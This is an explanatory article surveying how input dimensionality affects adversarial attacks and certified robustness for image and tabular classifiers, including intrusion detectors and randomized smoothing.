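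The higher-resolution models may also look more robust than they are because the attacks were less thorough. On VizWiz, a set of questions about pictures, the 224-pixel CLIP model was 8.7% accurate under ordinary PGD and 8.2% accurate under Auto-PGD. At 336 pixels, the figures were 22.7% and 9.3%. Most of the gain under ordinary PGD therefore came from its failure to find harmful changes that existed. Both attacks took 100 steps at either size, and a larger picture may need a longer search.

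Higher resolution can also help a defender detect attacks. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) trained a detector to tell attacked ImageNet pictures from unattacked ones. For PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, its accuracy was 93% at 224 pixels per side and 98% at 512. The share of attacked pictures it missed fell from 5% to 1.5%, and the share of unattacked pictures it wrongly flagged fell from 8.7% to 2.6%.

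## What happens when features are added to tabular data?

Raising an image's resolution adds pixels that share a unit and a range, and an attacker can change each one slightly without making an impossible picture. But a new column in a table may be in years, dollars or counts. It may hold a category coded as zeros and ones, repeat information from other columns, or record something the attacker can't change. Tables also tend to have far fewer features than images, so adding twenty columns can make a large difference.

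*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an attack that ignores these differences. The model uses the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants to predict who will reoffend. To move one man from "medium-low" to "high" risk, the attack changed his race, his age from 80 to 18 and his earlier offences from 0 to 38, but left his age group at "greater than 45". This attack has no L-infinity budget, but standard FGSM and PGD don't check for contradictions either.

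### One row under three scalings

Suppose a lender's data has the four features below, and an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 alters one applicant's row. The last three columns show the most the attacker can change each value if the lender leaves the data unscaled, standardises each feature to a standard deviation of 1, or rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1.

| Column | Applicant's value | Standard deviation | Range in the data | Unscaled | Standardised | Rescaled to 0–1 |
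|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 10 | 20 to 80 | 0.1 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| Income | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 to $1,000,000 | $0.10 | $3,000 | $100,000 |
| Late payments | 1 | 2 | 0 to 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Unemployed (0 or 1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The attacker can hardly change the income in the standardised table but can more than triple it in the rescaled one. The rescaled table allows such a large change because of a single rich applicant. If the highest income were $200,000, the same budget would allow a change of only $20,000. Late payments come in whole numbers, and the standardised budget is too small to change the count by even one. The attacker also cannot switch the applicant to "unemployed" under any of the three scalings. In the standardised table, that would take a budget of 1/0.3, or 3.3, and a category that applies to only 1% of applicants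 would take a budget of 10.

Adding a column to a table doesn't change how the existing columns are scaled, so a fixed L-infinity budget still allows the same change to each of them. The same budget may allow a different amount of change in another table, because its columns may be scaled differently.

### Network traffic, from 12 features to 123

In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy published the largest of the experiments that add features to a single table. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect malicious network traffic. The networks had one to five hidden layers, used ReLU or one of two smoother activation functions, and took 12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or 123 features as input. They standardised the numerical columns and attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps.

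After dipping between 12 and 30 features in some configurations, the attack success rate rose steeply. The paper recommends a network with 30 features, one hidden layer and ReLUs, which kept the success rate below 30% at ε = 0.5, or half a standard deviation. The rate passed 50% and 60% against deep ReLU networks that used all 123 features, even after adversarial training. That comparison changes both the depth and the number of features, so it can't show how much either contributes.

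elShehaby and Matrawy explain the climb by saying that a wider input lets an attacker distribute small changes over dozens of less important features. An L-infinity budget isn't a total to distribute, however. What matters is how much weight the detector gives to the added features compared with the evidence they carry, as in the linear classifiers that combine strong and weak features.

The importance scores allow a rough calculation. Each score compares a feature's variance between classes with its variance within them, so it is roughly proportional to the square of the feature's strength. The top 12 features have about 95% of the total, so if strengths are equal within each group, each of the 12 is about 13 times as strong as each of the other 111. Suppose the features are independent and a linear classifier weights each in proportion to its strength. Adding the 111 weak features then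 raises the average margin by 5% but the L1 norm of the weights by 70%. As a result, the L-infinity budget that causes 50% error falls by 38%, while the equivalent L2 budget rises by about 3%. Real traffic features are correlated and these detectors aren't linear, but the calculation shows that the attack's success rate can rise steeply as features are added without any special freedom to spread changes across them.

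The calculation doesn't predict the dip. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that with only 12 heavily weighted features, any perturbation disturbs the most important ones. But an attacker can disturb the same 12 features by the same amount when the detector uses 30, so this can't be the whole reason. A better explanation is that features 13 to 30 carry more evidence than their scores imply. The test scores each feature alone, so it misses features that are informative only in combination. Without any perturbation, the network with one hidden layer missed 5.4% of malicious traffic with 12 features and 0.1% with 30. The extra evidence would widen the margins and make the detector harder to fool.

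Since the researchers added features in order of importance, each larger set also contains weaker features on average. To separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of their strength, they would have to add features in random order or compare different sets of 30 features. The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that adding *weak* features to a detector that already works makes a fixed L-infinity budget more damaging.

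Categorical features may also exaggerate the climb. The detectors receive the destination's region and the type of application as one-hot features, and the attacks appear to treat these as ordinary numbers. At ε = 0.3, an attack could turn a connection from 100% web traffic into 70% web traffic and 30% email, which no real connection can be. The dataset had between 80 and 90 columns before encoding, so dozens of the 123 features may be one-hot. If most of them rank low, they enter the detector late, and part of the climb comes from impossible traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that gradient attacks are practical against these systems, because traffic features constrain one another and outsiders can't see a detector's gradients.

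Gradient masking is another reason to be cautious about the recommended network's low attack success rates. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLUs to this effect, in which the gradient is zero or misleading and the attack misses harmful changes. An attack that doesn't follow the gradient might find them.

### Eleven datasets with 5 to 105 features

*TabAttackBench* tests five attacks on four models (logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers) across many tables, with numerical columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For every combination, it reports the budget at which the success rate levels off. If this budget is low, small changes do nearly all the damage the attack can do. The last column gives the range of these budgets for FGSM across the four models.

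| Dataset | Features | Numerical features | Rows | Budget at which success levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 5 | 5,404 | 0.3 to 1 |
| WineQuality-White | 11 | 11 | 4,898 | 0.3 |
| WineQuality-Red | 11 | 11 | 1,599 | 0.3 |
| Electricity | 14 | 7 | 45,312 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| house_16H | 16 | 16 | 22,784 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| jm1 | 21 | 21 | 10,885 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Higgs | 28 | 28 | 1,000,000 | 0.07 |
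| BreastCancer | 30 | 30 | 569 | 0.3 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 50 | 130,064 | 0.07 to 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 58 | 8 | 16,644 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Adult | 105 | 6 | 32,561 | 0.3 to 1 |

The median budget does not visibly rise or fall with the number of features, d. The rank correlation between the two is −0.12, where −1 would mean that every increase in d came with a lower median budget.

A trend does appear if we count only the numerical features (correlation −0.59). This is arguably the better count for FGSM, because it changed at most about 1% of the coded features when it attacked neural networks on the three datasets that have them. On Adult, that leaves six of the 105 features to exploit. We would expect this trend if only the numerical features helped the attacker.

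But the number of rows predicts the budget slightly better, with a correlation of −0.64. The three largest datasets have the three lowest median budgets. A table with more rows is more likely to contain extreme values, which stretch the range of a column, so a tenth of the range covers more standard deviations. The apparent effect of d could therefore come from the scaling, but eleven datasets are too few to tell.

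*TabAttackBench* suggests that one-hot encoding may dilute a perturbation by adding dimensions. Dilution could happen with an L2 budget but not with an L-infinity one. The distance between 0 and 1 is a simpler reason why categories stay the same. At a budget of 0.3, the feature for the true category can fall to 0.7 and the others can rise to 0.3, so the true category still has the highest value. Changing the category would take a budget of at least 0.5.

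The success rates themselves can also mislead. In their 2024 study, He and colleagues attacked five datasets with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and reported these figures for FGSM against logistic regression:

| Dataset | Features after encoding | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| COMPAS | 23 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 98.2% | 96.9% |
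| German Credit | 63 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Adult | 102 | 85.3% | 85.0% |

Apart from Breast Cancer, success rises with the number of features, but it also matches the accuracy almost exactly. All five tasks have two classes. If the attack reversed every answer, it would make the right answers wrong and the wrong ones right, and the share of wrong answers afterwards would equal the original accuracy. So the attack was probably strong enough to reverse nearly everything on every dataset, which leaves no room for d to have an effect. (COMPAS has 23 features here and 58 in the later benchmark, because the researchers prepared the data differently.)

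Attack settings can also distort such curves. Against one of the transformers on MiniBooNE, BIM's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, and the drop disappeared when the researchers used more, smaller steps.

### Synthetic tables with 5, 15 and 25 features

Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, varied the number of features more directly. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. It takes a new table's training rows as part of its input and needs no further training. Scholten generated six datasets, two each with 5, 15 and 25 standardised features, all informative, and used a search to estimate the minimum L-infinity distortion for each test row.

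Under PGD, that distortion tended to fall as the number of features grew. FGSM showed no consistent trend, but it needed much larger budgets than PGD throughout, so it evidently missed many successful attacks.

Scholten attributes the PGD result to the larger space of perturbations, but the way the data were generated suggests a more specific reason. The scikit-learn function used keeps the gap between the classes in any one feature at the same few possible values, but mixes noise from all the features into each one. With d features, the noise in each therefore has a standard deviation of about √(d/3), which is 1.3 for 5 features and 2.9 for 25. After standardisation, each feature separates the classes less well in the wider tables. A fixed L-infinity budget should then do more damage, for the same reason as in a linear classifier whose features weaken as their number grows.

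This is a bachelor's thesis with six small datasets, so it is suggestive at most. PGD also performs poorly against TabPFN. In another of Scholten's experiments, on breast cancer records with a budget of 0.25, a direct PGD attack fooled TabPFN on 12 of 142 test rows. An attack on logistic regression produced 39 adversarial examples, and 37 of them also fooled TabPFN. If PGD misses that many successful attacks, a trend in its results may partly reflect how well PGD works at each number of features.

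### Attacks that must produce a possible row

All the attacks above may produce rows that could never occur. In 2024, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, introduced an attack (CAA) that has to respect four kinds of rule:

- some features can't change
- each feature stays within set bounds
- whole numbers stay whole, and categories stay valid
- relations between features hold, so a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

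CAA first runs a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, penalises broken rules and repairs some of them after each step. Where this fails, a genetic search repeatedly combines and alters the most promising rows. The researchers count a row that breaks a rule as a failed attack. By that standard, LowProFool, an earlier tabular attack that ignores such rules, had almost no effect on any of their four datasets.

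The table gives averages over five neural networks, calculated from the published accuracies. The attacks target only the class that matters most in each task, such as phishing addresses. The budget is an L2 norm of 0.5, and the third column shows how much each feature can change if the budget is spread evenly.

| Task | Features | Budget per feature | Accuracy without attack | After the gradient attack | After CAA | Correct answers CAA overturned |
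|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 28 | 0.094 | 67.7% | 18.3% | 12.9% | 81% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 0.063 | 93.4% | 34.3% | 27.6% | 70% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 0.037 | 76.5% | 47.3% | 45.2% | 41% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 0.018 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 32% |

Here the damage falls steadily as the number of features rises, the opposite of what elShehaby and Matrawy found. This could be partly because a fixed L2 budget allows less change per feature in a wider table. That may matter for the intensive care data, where increasing the budget tenfold reduced accuracy from 45% to 5%. On the botnet data, the same increase reduced accuracy only from 65% to 62%, so the size of the budget was not the main limit on the attack there.

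The botnet data have 360 rules, and the attacker can change only 432 of the 756 features. The gradient attack found no valid adversarial example for any of the five networks. The genetic search was also stopping too early. With 1,000 rounds instead of 100, it reduced the accuracy of two more networks from 94% and 41% to zero. If the other three networks' results stayed the same, CAA would overturn about 60% of correct answers on the botnet data, more than on the intensive care data, and the steady decline with d would disappear. Two networks still lost almost no accuracy. They may be robust, or the search may still be too weak.

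Rules also change what an added feature does for the attacker. Suppose a table has columns for savings and investments, and an analyst adds a third for their total, in the same units. An attacker who ignores the rules can now move the total by ε as well, but one who obeys them gains nothing, because the total has to follow from the other two. Savings and investments could both rise by ε before, but now their combined rise can't exceed ε, because the total can't change by more than that. So if the attacker has to keep the table consistent and the model's answers for real rows stay the same, adding a column calculated from existing ones can reduce the damage from a fixed L-infinity budget but can't increase it.

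## What if the attacker can change only some of the features?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker could change every feature, but in practice an attacker may control only some of them. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, for example, the attacker can change only 42 of a network-traffic detector's features. These describe properties such as the number, size and timing of the packets that the attacker's own machine sends. The attacker doesn't control how the victim's server responds.

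Let d still be the number of features the model reads, and let k be the number the attacker can change. We call those k features open and the rest closed.

### The rule for randomly chosen features

The largest shift in a linear classifier's score is still ε times the dual norm of the weights, counting only the features the attacker can change. For an L-infinity budget, that norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker can change k of the d features, chosen at random, the largest shift is ε(k/d)‖w‖₁ on average.

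For other norms, Godfrey and colleagues apply the same argument to the sum of |w_j|^q, where q is the exponent of the dual norm. The open features account for k/d of this sum on average. Taking the q-th root gives a largest shift of about

ε(k/d)^(1/q)‖w‖_q.

Restricting an attacker to k of the d features multiplies the largest score change they can cause by about (k/d)^(1/q). This factor is exact on average for L-infinity, where q is 1. For L2, where q is 2, it is a good approximation when the attacker can still change many features and no few weights dominate. The restriction changes neither the weights nor the scores of unattacked inputs, so success should depend on ε and k only through ε(k/d)^(1/q). To offset losing half the features, an attacker therefore has to double ε under L-infinity but only multiply it by √2 under L2. The L2 result agrees with the √(d/m) law that Fawzi and colleagues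 proved for random subspaces of dimension m.

The rule breaks down for L1, where q is infinite and 1/q is zero, because it implies that closing features never matters. An L1 attacker puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so closing that feature reduces the attack's effect per unit of budget by only the difference between its weight and the largest one still open. Godfrey and colleagues estimate this loss by comparing the largest of k normally distributed weights with the largest of d. The table shows how much larger ε must be to make up for the closed features, using their estimate for L1 with d = 784.

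| Share of features open | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.07 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10 times | 2.1 times |

### Do neural networks follow the rule?

In 2023, Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For every image, they drew a new random set of open features and ran 16 steps of PGD. They tested 32 budgets and 32 values of k on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on ImageNet. They had to choose the step size carefully because with some standard choices the attack never used its full budget.

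For each k, they plotted the success rate against ε. The curves for different values of k were far apart, but they nearly coincided when plotted against ε·k/d for L-infinity and ε√(k/d) for L2. This held for all three datasets and, on MNIST, also for L2 attacks in random subspaces whose directions mix all the features. The paper shows the match only in plots and gives no measure of fit. Its success rate also includes images that the network misclassified before the attack, which were about 27% of the images for the ResNet50.

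The L1 results were less consistent. As expected, preventing the attacker from changing some features made little difference when a large share could still be changed. The estimate based on the largest weight helped align the curves for the smallest values of k, but it overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell as the budget grew, so PGD was probably missing attacks that existed.

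A later experiment helps explain why L1 attackers lose so little. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed but capped the change to any single feature. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 or less. On ImageNet, with an L1 budget of 20, one attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded 89% of the time without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255. Using the whole budget under that cap means changing at least 1,275 features. Many features must therefore be nearly as useful to the attacker as the best one, so an attacker who can't change a random subset of them still has plenty of others to use. The results were less consistent for adversarially trained networks.

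Godfrey and colleagues also report that success drops significantly only when k/d falls below about 10%, but the rule has no threshold there. Under L-infinity, letting the attacker change only 10% of the features is equivalent to cutting the budget to a tenth, which makes little difference if the original budget was more than ten times what the attack needed. Suppose an undefended network fails at a budget of 0.5/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can then defeat it by changing a sixteenth of its features. If the network instead withstands budgets up to 6/255, protecting a quarter of its features is enough to stop the same attacker. The 10% figure depends on the budget and the network, so it isn't a general safety margin.

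The rule must also fail when k/d is very small. If an attacker could change fewer than 0.2% of the features, fooling the network that fails at 0.5/255 would require changes larger than the whole pixel range. The changes become too large for the gradient to predict their effect well before k/d gets that small. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing one more pixel in attacks that may set a few pixels to any value. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from a standard robustness benchmark, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

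### A fixed number of open features

In a linear model, attacking k of the d input features differs from attacking a model that has only k features. If all d weights have size 1/√d, an attacker who can change k features by up to ε each can shift the score by up to εk/√d. A model with only k features would have weights of size 1/√k, and the attacker could shift its score by up to ε√k, which is larger by a factor of √(d/k). Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the two attacks are effectively the same, but their experiments vary k while d stays fixed.

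The dilution argument works best when the attacker can change only k of the d features, which makes the largest shift εk/√d under an L-infinity budget. If k stays fixed while d grows, this shift shrinks like 1/√d, whereas it grows like √d when the attacker can change every feature. With k fixed, the largest shift is ε√(k/d) for L2 and ε/√d for L1, so both also shrink like 1/√d.

The table applies this to the earlier example in which a fixed amount of evidence is spread over more and more features. The error without an attack is 2.3% for every d, and the L-infinity budget is 0.1.

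| Features (d) | All open | 100 open | A tenth open | 10√d open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| 400 | 50% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| 2,500 | 99.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

If the attacker can change only 100 features, the attack becomes almost harmless as the total number of features, d, grows. If the attacker can change a fixed *share* of the features, the damage still grows with d, although it starts from a lower level. The dividing line between these two cases is where the number of features the attacker can change grows like √d.

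Features that make a classifier vulnerable can help protect it if the attacker can't change them. The earlier classifier, with 100 strong and 2,400 weak features, had 90% error under an L-infinity budget of 0.1 when the attacker could change every feature. If the attacker can change only the strong features, the error is 0.6%. It would be 15.9% without the weak features, which add evidence that the attacker can't alter. If the attacker can change only the weak features, the error is 74%, so protecting the strong features isn't enough.

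This protection works only if the features the attacker can't change contain evidence and the model uses it. If a network still relies on the same k features that the attacker can change, adding features doesn't help.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, consider a more powerful attacker, who can change any k features by any amount. A linear classifier fails even if k is 1, because a large enough change to one feature outweighs all the others. Their classifier scores how strongly each feature's value favours one class over the other, discards the k highest and k lowest scores, and adds up the rest.

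They prove two results for features with independent noise and strength c/√d, where c is a constant, when k grows like d^a. If a is below 1/2, this classifier does almost as well for large d as it would with no attack. If a is above 1/2, no classifier does better than guessing for large d. For the three image sizes used earlier, √d is 28, 55 and 388.

The threshold is at √d because each feature's values are distributed almost identically in the two classes. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the two distributions overlap in all but about 0.8c/√d of their probability. An attacker therefore has to change only about 0.8c√d of an input's d features to make it look like a typical member of the other class. For c = 2 and d = 2,500, that is about 80 features.

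### Attacks in a few directions

An attacker may also be limited to a few directions in the input space, each changing many features at once. This often happens when the attacker can't see the model's gradient and has to find a harmful change by trial and error, because searching fewer directions takes fewer attempts.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, study how often such attacks succeed under an L2 budget. The answer depends on two quantities:

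- The first is the score divided by the length of its gradient. For a linear classifier, this is the distance to the decision boundary.
- The second is the alignment α, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies within the permitted directions.

If a network is close to linear near its inputs, an attacker with budget ε can flip the class of any input whose distance, measured in this way, is at most about αε. Restricting the directions therefore has about the same effect as multiplying the budget by α. If a share δ of inputs has poorer alignment, the theorem's guaranteed success rate falls by δ.

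For k random directions, α is about √(k/d), which again gives the L2 rule. If the inputs are normally distributed and a linear classifier's boundary passes through the centre of the data, an attacker with √d random directions and a budget of d^(1/4) can flip 68% of the inputs in the attacked class. For d = 150,528, that means 388 directions and a budget of 19.7, about 5% of a typical input's length.

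A chosen subspace does better than a random one if it contains more than k/d of the gradient's squared length. An attacker can find such a subspace by computing the gradient for many inputs and keeping the k directions that these gradients share most strongly (the top eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). If these directions contain 90% of the squared length on average, the theorem implies that they contain at least half of the gradient's length for at least 87% of inputs. If the network is nearly linear, an attacker needs at most twice the unrestricted budget for those inputs, even if k is a tiny fraction of d.

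Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data, on networks trained on MNIST with and without adversarial training, and on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The measured attack success rates were always at least as high as the bounds. On simulated data and MNIST, the gradients shared one direction much more strongly than any other, and attacks along this direction alone quickly became effective as the budget grew.

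The theory covers only L2 budgets and two classes. For neural networks, it also requires the hidden weights to be random or, in two-layer networks, to barely change during training. Most of its bounds are lower bounds on the attacker's success, so they can't show that a restricted attacker is harmless. An attack can be impossible, however large the change, if the region the attacker is trying to reach is convex and the permitted directions are perpendicular to the gradient.

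### Choosing what to change

For images, patterns that vary slowly across the picture are a good choice of subspace. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted an L2 attack on ImageNet pictures to such patterns. The last two columns compare the length of the resulting changes, calculated from their mean squared errors, with the prediction for a random subspace of the same size.

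| Directions available | Success rate | L2 length relative to unrestricted attack | Prediction for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 56% | 2.4 | 32 |

An attacker who can use only 1.6% of the directions needs a change just 1.6 times as long as one who can use them all. If the network is nearly linear, those directions account for about 40% of the gradient's squared length. The figure of 2.4 in the last row is probably too low, because the attack failed on the harder images.

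Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether smooth patterns work well because they are smooth or because they reduce the search space. Under an L-infinity budget, smooth patterns always worked better than equally large sets of random, medium-frequency or high-frequency patterns. They beat the unrestricted attack only against defended networks, and not in every setting. The best unrestricted attack can never be weaker than a restricted one, so these gains come from a faster search or from changes that transfer better to other models. Attackers who can't see the gradient still use the method. For example, *GSBA^K* (2025) searches 9,408 smooth patterns instead of all 150,528 directions.

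Choosing individual features also helps the attacker. If a linear classifier has Gaussian weights, the largest 10% of them make up 26% of the L1 norm. An L-infinity attacker who picks those features needs about 3.9 times the unrestricted budget, compared with 10 times for a random 10%. *AutoAdversary* (2022) chose features for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on every image by changing an average of 320 of the 3,072 features by up to 8/255. Doubling the budget to 16/255 reduced the number of features needed to 131, slightly less than half, as we would expect if the attack drops the least useful features first.

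When the features the attacker can change all come from one source, k/d can be a poor guide to the damage. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) attacked models that combine several types of input, one type at a time, and found that the types differed greatly in vulnerability. Attacks that concentrated on the more vulnerable type were stronger.

Choosing which features to change helps the attacker most when they can change very few features, but completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports attacks that could change 50 of 50,176 pixels. The target was XCiT, an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks, and the stronger of two existing attacks left it correct on only 30.5% of images. Under the L-infinity rule, changing 50 randomly chosen pixels would be equivalent to a budget of at most 0.25/255 on every pixel, which should hardly affect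 such a network.

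## Can robustness to an L-infinity budget be guaranteed in high dimensions?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a certain distance of an input alters the model's prediction, and that distance is the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget.

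Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size, but its certificates are for L2, and converting them to L-infinity divides the radius by √d. Other methods prove L-infinity robustness directly, but their certified accuracies are still low for larger images or larger budgets.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier that returns the base classifier's most frequent answer under random noise. The procedure for one input has four steps:

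1. Make 100 copies of the input, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and take the base classifier's most frequent answer as the candidate class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p on the true probability of the candidate class, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high.
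4. If p is above one half, return the candidate class with a certified L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(97.7%) is about 2. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, the certified radius is 1. The general formula is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. The procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler formula in step 4.

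An attacker who moves the input by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so only the noise along δ affects the vote. That noise has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of features. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away, so the candidate class keeps its majority until the shift reaches that length. Cohen and colleagues prove that the class probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

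The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, p is only about 99.993%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

### From an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius

The corners of an L-infinity cube lie at an L2 distance of ε√d from its center, so the cube fits inside a ball of radius R only if ε is at most R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 features, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. For a photograph with 150,528 features, even an L2 radius of 1 guarantees only about 0.7/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image.

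The table converts the results of Cohen and colleagues from 2019, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Pictures | L2 radius | Guaranteed L-infinity radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 6.9/255 | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 49% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 1.0/255 | 29% |
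| ImageNet | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% |

A guarantee at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Since the radius can be at most 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and at least 3.2 on ImageNet, where it would be more than three times the pixel range.

Researchers have since improved smoothing, for example by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classification. *LipNeXt* (2026) still objects that a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) addresses the second objection, and includes L-infinity certificates for CIFAR-10 computed on a Raspberry Pi.

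### Can another kind of noise do better?

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, which suits an L2 ball. Three papers from 2020 examined whether some other noise would suit the L-infinity cube better.

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent across features, with the same symmetric distribution and standard deviation σ in each. For given vote shares, they prove that the L-infinity radius is at most of order σ/√d. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the features. Noise typically moves this sum by σ√d, while an attacker who moves every feature by ε moves it by εd, so an ε of about σ/√d is enough to change the result.
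- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. The noise must then be strong enough to hide any shift within the budget, including a shift to a corner. They prove that its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the features, and conclude that dividing the Gaussian L2 radius by √d is almost optimal.
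- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, also let the noise distribution vary from input to input. They assume that the certificate uses only the vote share, and that any two inputs at an L-infinity distance of 1 or more remain distinguishable after the noise. For vote shares not too far above one half, the certified radius is then at most of order 1/√d.

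Some types of noise guarantee a much smaller radius than Gaussian noise. Kumar and colleagues show that if each feature's noise is uniform, the L-infinity radius is below 2√3·σ/d, however large the majority. For σ = 0.5 and d = 3,072, this bound is 0.14/255, while Gaussian noise with a 97.7% majority gives a radius of 4.6/255. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, changing the shape of the noise at a fixed σ barely changed the base classifier's accuracy, so there was no accuracy gain to make up for a smaller radius.

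Yang and colleagues mention two possible ways around the barrier. A certificate could use more information about the base classifier than its vote share, although one existing method that does this is 100 times slower. It might also make use of having more than two classes, a case their theorem doesn't cover.

### Larger pictures can tolerate more noise

The factor of 1/√d applies to the radius at a fixed noise level, but a higher-resolution image can remain recognisable under stronger noise. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for images with twice as many pixels per side. Averaging each two-by-two block before classification halves the noise, so the noise can be twice as strong for the same vote share. The L2 radius then doubles and the L-infinity radius stays the same. The minimum distortions change in the same way when pixels are copied.

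This is compatible with the result of Blum and colleagues, because the noise grows like √d, as their result requires. They argue that noise this strong must eventually overwhelm images whose pixel values have a fixed range, but it doesn't have to if many pixels carry the same information. Yang and colleagues exclude this case with their second assumption, which they call very mild. But the assumption covers every pair of inputs at an L-infinity distance of 1, including two photographs that differ in a single pixel, which an image classifier doesn't have to tell apart.

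In practice, though, the ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues tolerated only slightly more noise than their CIFAR-10 networks. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy from 77% to 47% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 44% on ImageNet. Since √d is seven times as large for ImageNet, the L-infinity guarantees were much weaker there. The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as resolution, so the comparison doesn't show how resolution alone affects noise tolerance.

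*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound that, for Gaussian noise, limits the L2 radius to roughly 5σ for any d. The bound contains a factor of 1/√d, but this is cancelled by another factor, the typical length of the noise, which grows like √d when the noise is Gaussian.

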